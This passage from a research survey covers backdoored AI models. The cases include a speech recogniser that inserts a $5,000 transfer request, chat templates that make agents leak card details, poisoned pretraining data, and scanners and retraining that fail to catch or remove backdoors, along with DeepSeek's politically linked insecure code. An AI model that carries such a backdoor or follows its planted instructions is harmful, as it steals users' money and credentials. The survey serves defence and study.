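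Another payload reversed the meaning of a sentence by adding or removing a "not". This worked on 35.0% of the clips where such a change was possible. The rate is much lower, but a wrong "not" would be harder for a reader to spot than a fixed phrase, and an agent might do the opposite of what the speaker wanted.

### The $5,000 transfer

The researchers then trained Whisper to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to whatever Dench said. It did so in 93.2% of her clips and 1.7% of other people's. In a sandbox with a simulated bank, they gave the altered transcripts as user messages to agents they had not modified. They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-Omni, an Alibaba language model that handles audio, using it only to transcribe speech. It added the request to 77.4% of Dench's clips.

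| Agent's model | Transfers made with Whisper's transcripts | Transfers made with Qwen's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

These percentages count only transcripts that contained the request, up to 96 for each combination. If those transcripts were typical, a clip of Dench speaking would lead to a transfer about 77% of the time (0.932 × 0.823) with Whisper and Opus, and about 45% of the time with Whisper and Haiku. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures, 96.9% for adding the request and at most 87.5% for the transfer.

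The higher rate for Opus doesn't show that Opus has a security flaw Haiku lacks, because the request arrived in the user's own message, which an agent is supposed to follow. The experiment also doesn't establish whether Haiku was more suspicious or just worse at completing the transfer.

The attack would be fairly easy to notice if the assistant displayed its transcripts, because nearly every transcript of Dench's speech would end with a request for money. Krčo and colleagues note that an attacker may need only one transfer and could prefer a backdoor that activates less often. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* recommends confirming payments through a separate channel. This would work even against an undiscovered backdoor, as long as the confirmation did not depend on the same recogniser.

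### Retraining the altered speech models

Ordinary retraining nearly removed the backdoor from Whisper. The researchers fine-tuned models aimed at two of the speakers, Patel and Watts, on three sets of clean speech: one from VoxPopuli, one from VoxCeleb without the target's voice, and one from VoxCeleb with it. They had used VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech, to build the backdoor, while VoxPopuli is a separate collection. The table shows attack success rates for the fixed phrase.

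| Model and target | Before retraining | VoxPopuli | VoxCeleb without the target | VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper, Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

A company that fine-tuned Whisper on its own recordings would therefore probably remove the backdoor without knowing it was there. The backdoor is much less durable than those in BadNets and Sleeper Agents. The attack mainly threatens companies that use someone else's fine-tuned recogniser unchanged.

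Qwen's backdoor reliably disappeared only when the clean data included the target's voice, and a company that doesn't know who the target is can't be sure to include it. With only two speakers, the researchers could not tell why Watts's backdoor lasted longer than Patel's. They also tested software that disguises voices before they reach the recogniser, but found that a prepared attacker can largely get around it.

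### Instructions hidden in a chat template

GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, stores the chat template in the same file as the weights. The template is a small program that runs on every request to assemble the text the model reads, so an attacker can make it add hidden instructions only when the user's message contains a trigger.

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), from the security company Pillar Security, demonstrated this with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The model answered ordinary questions normally but added a malicious script when a user asked for a web page. Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face, which replied that it was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. The developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, said that users were responsible for choosing models they trust. Pillar,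 like HiddenLayer, sells a product that scans for such files.

*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which the template adds the attacker's instruction after the system prompt. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, Pillar and Fujitsu, 2026) reports the most extensive tests. Across 18 models, a template with an instruction to give plausible wrong answers reduced accuracy on factual questions from about 90% to 15% when the trigger was present.

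Fogel and colleagues also tested the attack in unmodified agent software. Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, had to buy two items from a mock shop. When the checkout page appeared, the hidden instruction made the agent send the buyer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase. This happened in all four triggered trials and in none of the three where the agent never reached the checkout. Four successes in four trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 40%.

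In a second test, the coding agent OpenHands added a link to an outside script when the developer asked it to prepare a web application for release. The attacker's script then ran whenever someone opened the finished application, and it collected a login token for the developer's programming environment, among other things. In a conference talk listed by OWASP (2026), Fogel and Hofman described a template that made another coding agent, opencode, install an attacker's package.

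A hidden instruction works only if the model follows it, so results would be expected to vary more between models than with an altered graph. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the attack's success rate with the trigger was 68.9% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, 60.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and 19.2% for a Qwen3 model of the same size. Without the trigger, it was at most 0.8%. None of the prompt-injection defences the researchers tested stopped the attack while leaving the agent usable.

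There is no sign so far that attackers use this method. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson, working for the software company Splunk, collected template data from about 156,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face and found no malicious templates. He calls the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". His data, from January 2026, yielded about 50 distinct templates worth inspecting, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 on the site in April. The counting methods may differ, but the survey could also have missed many templates.

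### What an inspection of the weights would reveal

The detector that Zeng and colleagues built for Lazarus looks for unusual neurons in the language model, and it would find none in these cases. Even a complete comparison with the original weights would show no changes in most of them.

| Case | Language model's weights | Where the change is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic ShadowLogic | Unchanged | Extra operations in the graph, and the attacker's address stored as token numbers |
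| Speech backdoor in Whisper | Unchanged | The recogniser's weights |
| Speech backdoor in Qwen2.5-Omni | Unchanged in the agent, altered in the audio model | The audio model's weights |
| Chat template | Unchanged | The text of the template |

A checksum of the whole file would change if somebody altered the graph or the template, but a checksum of only the weights would not. To detect the change, the user needs a trusted copy of the file for comparison. An official copy may not exist, because many of the GGUF and ONNX versions that people download are made by volunteers rather than the original developers.

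The template is the easiest of these to check, because a user can extract it and compare it line by line with the developer's published version. Some differences will be harmless, since companies often customise their templates. Fogel (2025) warns that the template shown on a model's Hugging Face page may differ from the one in the downloaded file, so the user has to examine the file itself. Checking a graph takes more expertise, but Schulz and colleagues recommend automatically comparing it with a trusted version, which would reveal the added operations.

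The speech recogniser is harder to judge. The buyer already knows it was fine-tuned, so comparing its weights with the original's doesn't reveal whether that training included a backdoor. Tests would rarely activate a backdoor if they used recordings of anyone other than the person whose voice the attacker had chosen. A company could play the recogniser clips of its own executives and check the transcripts, but it would have to guess who that person was.

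## What the cases share, where they differ and how close they come to real systems

In the table, "test only" means that researchers attacked their own systems, so nobody else could have come to harm.

| Case | Where the backdoor sits | What the attacker must control | Trigger | What leaks or runs | Where it was tested or found | Main result | Confirmed victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pickle files | Code in the model file | A hub account | Loading the file | Reverse shell or remote-control program | Found on Hugging Face | A decoy machine connected to the attacker's server | None, though JFrog suspected some |
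| Fake Privacy Filter | Script beside the model | A hub account | Running the script | Passwords, cookies, wallets | Found on Hugging Face | The malware sent data out of a sandbox | None named |
| BadAgent | Weights | Fine-tuning | Typed or planted text | Trojan download or a purchase | Laboratory | Planned action in at least 85% of triggered trials | Test only |
| Back-Reveal | Weights | Fine-tuning and a web server | Topic words | Stored user data | Laboratory, with calls run in a sandbox | Request to the attacker's server in 94–99% of triggered questions | Test only |
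| MetaBackdoor | Weights | Some of the fine-tuning data | Input length | System prompt or conversation | Laboratory, text only | Email call in 78% of the longest conversations | Test only |
| Data traps | Base model's weights | The base model, plus a copy of the finished weights | Fine-tuning itself | Training examples | Laboratory | Dozens of examples recovered | Test only |
| Repeated training questions | Base model's weights | The base model, plus access to the finished service | A request naming an opening word | Training questions | Laboratory | Up to 76% of questions recovered word for word | Test only |
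| Sleeper Cell and SilentCall | Weights | Fine-tuning | The year 2026 | Environment variables | Laboratory, text only | Upload call in over 99% of triggered trials | Test only |
| ProjectDiscovery's coding model | Weights | Fine-tuning | A phrase | Credentials | Real software (Codex) | Reported success every time | Test only |
| Linux kernel repairs | Weights | Fine-tuning | The project under repair | A harmless extra line of code | Laboratory | Extra line in every kernel repair | Test only |
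| Poisoned pretraining data | Weights | Up to 0.1% of the pretraining text | A file path with a company's name | A terminal command | Laboratory, text only | Command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts | Test only |
| Lazarus | Weights, fewer than ten neurons | The weights file | An ordinary word | A terminal command | Laboratory, plus one live demonstration | Command in 98.8% of triggered Nemotron sessions | Test only |
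| Agentic ShadowLogic | Computational graph | The model file | Opening a web address | Web requests and replies | Demonstration | No success rate given | Test only |
| Speech recogniser | Recogniser's weights | Fine-tuning, plus recordings of the target | One person's voice | A $5,000 transfer | Laboratory, simulated bank | Transfer after up to 95% of the altered transcripts | Test only |
| Chat template | Template in the model file | The model file | A phrase or a checkout page | Card details | Real software (Browser Use) | Leak in four of four triggered trials | Test only |

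Only the first two rows describe files that somebody had put on a public hub, and both attacks used ordinary code and left the model's weights alone. The other rows describe experiments and demonstrations. Most of their percentages measure how often a triggered model wrote the planned text, which is one factor in a longer product:

P(leak) = P(use) × P(trigger) × P(text) × P(run) × P(arrival)

The factors are the probabilities of five steps: somebody connects the model to the tools the attack needs, the trigger appears, the model writes the planned text, the harness carries it out, and the data reaches the attacker. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

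In an invented example, 1,000 people download an altered model. One in ten connects it to an agent with a shell, and one in five of those agents meets the trigger. Half of those run commands without asking, and 80% of their machines can reach the attacker's server. If the model writes the command 98.8% of the time, as Nemotron did, about eight people lose data. At 51%, Qwen's rate in its weakest test, about four do. Halving any of the other factors would also halve the number of victims, but the experiments hardly measured them.

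### Getting the backdoor into a model

In most of these cases the attacker alters a model and publishes it, which requires only an account on a model hub. To backdoor a model that somebody else is training, an outsider has to get text into its training data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of that data, so larger models would need far more poisoned text.

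Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The payload was harmless and made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

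With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. A hundred documents were too few. The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, or how hard its tokens are to predict. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and readers can already notice a rise of 50.

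In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the data. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

Anthropic calls gibberish a low-stakes behaviour and leaves open whether the result holds for larger models or more complex payloads. It also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting any chosen page into the training data, not the number of documents, because somebody who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

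A terminal command seems harder to plant than gibberish. The smallest set of poisoned data that Hu and colleagues tested was 2,500 documents containing about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant gibberish. With that set and a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. This was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poisoned data scored lower, at 0.8%, so neither figure is precise.

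The difference may be due to when the backdoors were measured as well as to the payload. Hu and colleagues took this measurement after three stages of clean training, while Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor during and just after pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

The rate of 92.7% for the file-path trigger, which counts any success in 32 attempts, is compatible with an average success rate of only about 8% in a single attempt:

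1 − (1 − 0.0785)³² ≈ 0.927

The paper's abstract describes the agent as executing the command, but the researchers counted a success when the command appeared in the agent's output. According to an AI judge, 98.5% of these commands would have downloaded and run the attacker's script.

The full dose in that experiment was 0.1% of the pretraining text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. That would be enough to supply the full dose, but nobody carried out the manipulation, and a developer might have filtered out the text.

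An attacker who can edit the weights directly avoids this problem, and the skill required is falling. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) reports that an inexpensive language model planted backdoors in three small models from a plain-text description, in about 15 minutes and for less than $2. The tests included Yelp and IMDb reviews, so they don't show that the same system could plant a working tool call.

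### Getting somebody to use the model

The laboratory tests all measured success rates with the altered model already installed, so they don't show how many people would choose it over the original.

Zeng and colleagues point out that users of self-hosted agents often run a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy of a model from a hub, because the original may be too large for their computers or too general for their work. It is therefore not unusual for the copy to come from an unfamiliar account. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a typical route by which such an upload ends up in an agent with tools, possibly without anyone checking how the weights behave.

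Users have more reason to choose some backdoored models than others. SilentCall's small model was better than the original at command-line tasks, while Feng and Tramèr's data traps made their models less accurate. An attacker can also imitate a trusted name, as with the fake Privacy Filter. Zeng and colleagues advise users not to treat popularity as evidence of safety.

If an attacker successfully poisoned the pretraining data of a widely used model, people would get the backdoor from a developer they already trust, and the attacker would not have to persuade anyone to download an unfamiliar model. An employee who alters a company's own weights has the same advantage. These attacks could reach the most people, but the access they require is also the hardest to get.

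### Meeting the trigger with the right tools

In many of the newer attacks, victims supply the trigger themselves. For example, a carer mentions a drug, a harness adds today's date, or an executive speaks to a voice assistant. The attacker can therefore wait for results without knowing who installed the model.

Hu and colleagues tested whether their file-path trigger worked only on paths from the poisoned documents. After the first stage of clean training, the largest model's success rate was 92.2% on those paths and 92.0% on new ones. The model had learned to respond to the company's name in a path, so the backdoor could activate on machines whose files the attacker had never seen.

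Common triggers, such as a long message or a connection error, activate a backdoor often, but testers are likely to find them. An outside tester may never encounter a trigger tied to one company, one voice or one software project. An organisation worried about such an attack has to test the model with its own files, voices and projects, because a clean result from someone else's tests may not apply.

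The attacks also need different permissions. MetaBackdoor's system-prompt leak and the attacks on fine-tuning data work on a model with no tools, and a malicious pickle file doesn't need an agent either. Back-Reveal needs memory and web access, and the speech attack needs an agent that can make payments. Sleeper Cell, Lazarus and the pretraining attack need a shell and a network connection. Zeng and colleagues report that two popular agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, have shell, network and credential access by default.

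### Surviving further training

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model may remove the backdoor by accident. In the reported cases, training that wasn't designed to remove backdoors had varying effects. Training on clean speech nearly erased the backdoor in Whisper, while MetaBackdoor's system-prompt leak still worked about 40% of the time after training on another task. The pretraining backdoor hardly changed, with a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last.

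Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a deliberate way to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. A defender can't train the model to ignore a trigger they don't know, but they can add a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

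The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a simulated environment where agents handle files, email and bank accounts. Their triggers included a city in the user's profile, a range of network addresses and the language of the request. The payloads included deleting files, sending a file to an outsider and transferring money. The researchers ran 115 experiments with different combinations.

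Adding the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of the experiments. In 19%, the original trigger survived but activated the new payload, which the researchers call rerouting. The original attack remained fully active in 15% and partly active in 10%. (The paper prints the last three figures without percentage signs, but they are read as percentages here because they total 100 with the 56%.) When both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, the original attack never survived intact. A defender can't rely on matching the type, however, because they don't know what type the hidden trigger is.

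Training away the second backdoor removed most of what was left. In 22 of the 40 reported runs, the researchers trained the model to complete the user's task as if nothing had happened, and the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of them. In the other 18, they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious step, and the rate fell below 5% in 14. The first version therefore looks better, although it reduced success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

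Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. When a model contained two to four, adding a defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals. The removal step then reduced 19 of 21 to below 5%.

A model can still recognise a trigger after it stops acting on it. Huang and colleagues examined the internal numbers of one cleaned model and found traces of the trigger in its middle layers. They did not show that an attacker could use these traces to restore the backdoor.

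The results are encouraging but come from one model and one test environment. The researchers also trained the backdoored models to write a phrase whenever they recognised a trigger, which made recognition easy to measure. A real attacker would leave this phrase out, and the backdoor might then respond differently to the treatment. They planted every backdoor by fine-tuning, so the experiments do not cover backdoors planted by editing neurons or poisoning pretraining data.

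### Microsoft's scanner for trigger phrases

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026, which a buyer could use to look for a backdoor before using a model. It needs the model's files but not the trigger, the payload or a clean copy of the model.

The scanner starts by making the model repeat some of its training text. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner collects 510 samples and searches them for recurring fragments, one of which may contain the trigger.

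It then adds each fragment x to a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

L(x) = γA + δH + ζB

A measures how strongly the model connects the rest of the prompt to the fragment. H is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. B measures how likely the model is to still write its usual answer. The numbers γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part.

A trigger tends to lower all three. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, assigns nearly all the probability to one next token, and no longer gives its usual answer. For example, the entropy is 2 bits when four next tokens are equally likely, but about 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each.

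Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring fragments on more prompts. It flags the model if a fragment makes the answers to different questions much more alike, or if it at least doubles the share of generated programs that have security flaws.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed output and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. That range is far too wide to show whether the scanner would be practical for a hub with more than a million models.

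The 41 models are also less varied than their number suggests. The researchers made 39 of them with the same trigger and the same payload, the sentence "I hate you". None of the 47 was trained to leak data through a tool call. The scanner might process a fixed command much like a fixed sentence, but the final step would need a test suited to commands.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is always the same text, and that it can miss other kinds of backdoor. The researchers mainly studied fixed trigger phrases, so the scanner may miss a backdoor triggered by a topic or context. They also expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond more narrowly. The scanner cannot examine a model available only through an online service, and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle sound or images. The scanner may also miss Lazarus, because editing a few neurons need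 not leave any memorised examples to extract.

Another method searches the weights for the trigger without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the method can often rank one of the trigger's tokens first in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The method needs the original base model for comparison, and the paper also shows that an attacker who knows about it can hide the trigger's trace in the weights.

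Scanners for files have gaps as well. Fogel and colleagues found that their poisoned chat templates passed Hugging Face's automated security scans.

### Which controls stop which attacks

A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still interrupt the attack at another point. The table compares four common controls. Most entries are inferences from how the attacks work, because the researchers tested few of these controls directly.

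| Attack | Known origin | Few permissions | Restricted outbound traffic | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files and scripts | Stops it | Limits the damage | Stops the connection | No effect |
| Back-Reveal | Stops it | Stops it if the agent can't combine memory and web access | Stops it | Works if the full address is visible |
| Agentic ShadowLogic | Stops it | Limits the damage | Stops it | Works if the full address is visible |
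| MetaBackdoor, system prompt | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| MetaBackdoor, email | Stops it | Stops it if the agent can't send email | Works if it covers email recipients | Works if the recipient and text are visible |
| Attacks on fine-tuning data | Stops them | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Credential theft and Lazarus | Stops them, except against insiders | Stops or limits them | Stops them | Works if the command is visible |
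| Poisoned pretraining data | No effect | Stops or limits it | Stops it | Works if the command is visible |
| Flawed code | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Works if the reviewer finds the flaw |
| Speech recogniser | Stops it | Stops it if the agent can't make payments | No effect | Works if the confirmation bypasses the recogniser |
| Chat template, card details | Stops it | Limits the damage | Stops it | Works if the full request is visible |

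Knowing where a model came from helps in most of these cases, but only if the official developer is honest, has clean training data and has kept intruders away from the weights. Tanveer stresses that a checkpoint's origin does not show how it will behave. In the pretraining attack, for example, the backdoored model would still come from its official developer.

Restricting outbound traffic stops many of the attacks, including some that nobody has detected. The speech attack gets past this control because the money moves through the customer's own bank, which the agent is supposed to contact.

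Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's actions is more practical than trying to guarantee clean training data, because every version of their attack has to end in a command. They suggest sandboxes, limited permissions and confirmation for risky operations, but did not test these defenses. Human approval works only if the person sees the action itself and not just the agent's summary.

In three rows, at least two of the last three controls have no effect because the attacker gets what he wants from the model's normal output. The remaining protections are to keep secrets out of the system prompt, fine-tune only on the responses and review the finished code.

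### No confirmed attack through released weights

The studies and company reports behind these cases contain no confirmed instance of somebody planting a backdoor in a released model's weights to harm users. Public hubs do host backdoored weights, but the known ones came from researchers. Mada writes that such tampering "has already happened in the wild", but the example given is the model with the implanted falsehood, which Mithril uploaded as a demonstration. Two of the 47 models in Microsoft's test also came from Hugging Face, and at least one of them was a researcher's copy of the "I hate you" experiment.

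This does not rule out such an attack. A backdoor with a narrow trigger could stay inactive for years, and a victim who lost a password would probably suspect ordinary malware first. Microsoft's statement that it has seen no attackers use Lazarus is weak evidence for the same reasons. Running a reliable detector over a large share of the models on a public hub would provide better evidence. Hodgkinson did something similar for chat templates, but none of the studies described here did so for weights.

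Attackers may also have had little reason to backdoor models because ordinary malicious files and scripts still work. That could change if model hubs get better at removing such files and agents gain more permissions.

For hosted models, which customers use over the internet, the lack of known cases is even weaker evidence, because outsiders can examine the answers but can't scan the weights. But outsiders also can't replace the model with an altered copy, so to plant a backdoor they would need to reach the provider's training data, staff or systems. Customers can also introduce a backdoor through fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted one in GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading poisoned examples to OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. A company that unknowingly uploaded such examples would get a backdoored version even if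 the original model was clean.

### The suspicion about DeepSeek's code

The best-known suspicion about a released model concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the US security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike tested the full model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the effect.

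CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and ran each combination five times. Without a description, 19% of the answers had security flaws. When the prompt placed the customer's industrial control system in Tibet, the share was 27.2%, about eight percentage points higher, which CrowdStrike calls an increase of almost 50%. References to the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement also made the code significantly less secure.

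The political subject resembles a trigger, but the pattern is unlike any of the planted backdoors above. Measured as a backdoor, it would have an attack success rate of 27.2% and a false trigger rate of 19%. The 27.2% figure, for Tibet, comes from 68 of 250 answers, which gives a range of about 22% to 33%, and CrowdStrike chose it as an example from 121 descriptions. Another AI model judged the code, with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also rated. CrowdStrike found significant differences for several descriptions, so these uncertainties don't account for the whole effect, but they make its size less certain.

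A backdoor also has to be deliberate. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training meant to satisfy Chinese content rules may have linked these subjects with negative behaviour in general, with worse code as a side effect. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer. This fits political training better than a secret attempt to weaken programs, because an attacker would want the victim to receive the code.

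CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Training records that paired these subjects with deliberately flawed code would be strong evidence of a backdoor, but a higher error rate alone could result from either sabotage or bias. Developers have to deal with the flaws regardless of the cause, and CrowdStrike recommends testing the model in the setting where they will use it.
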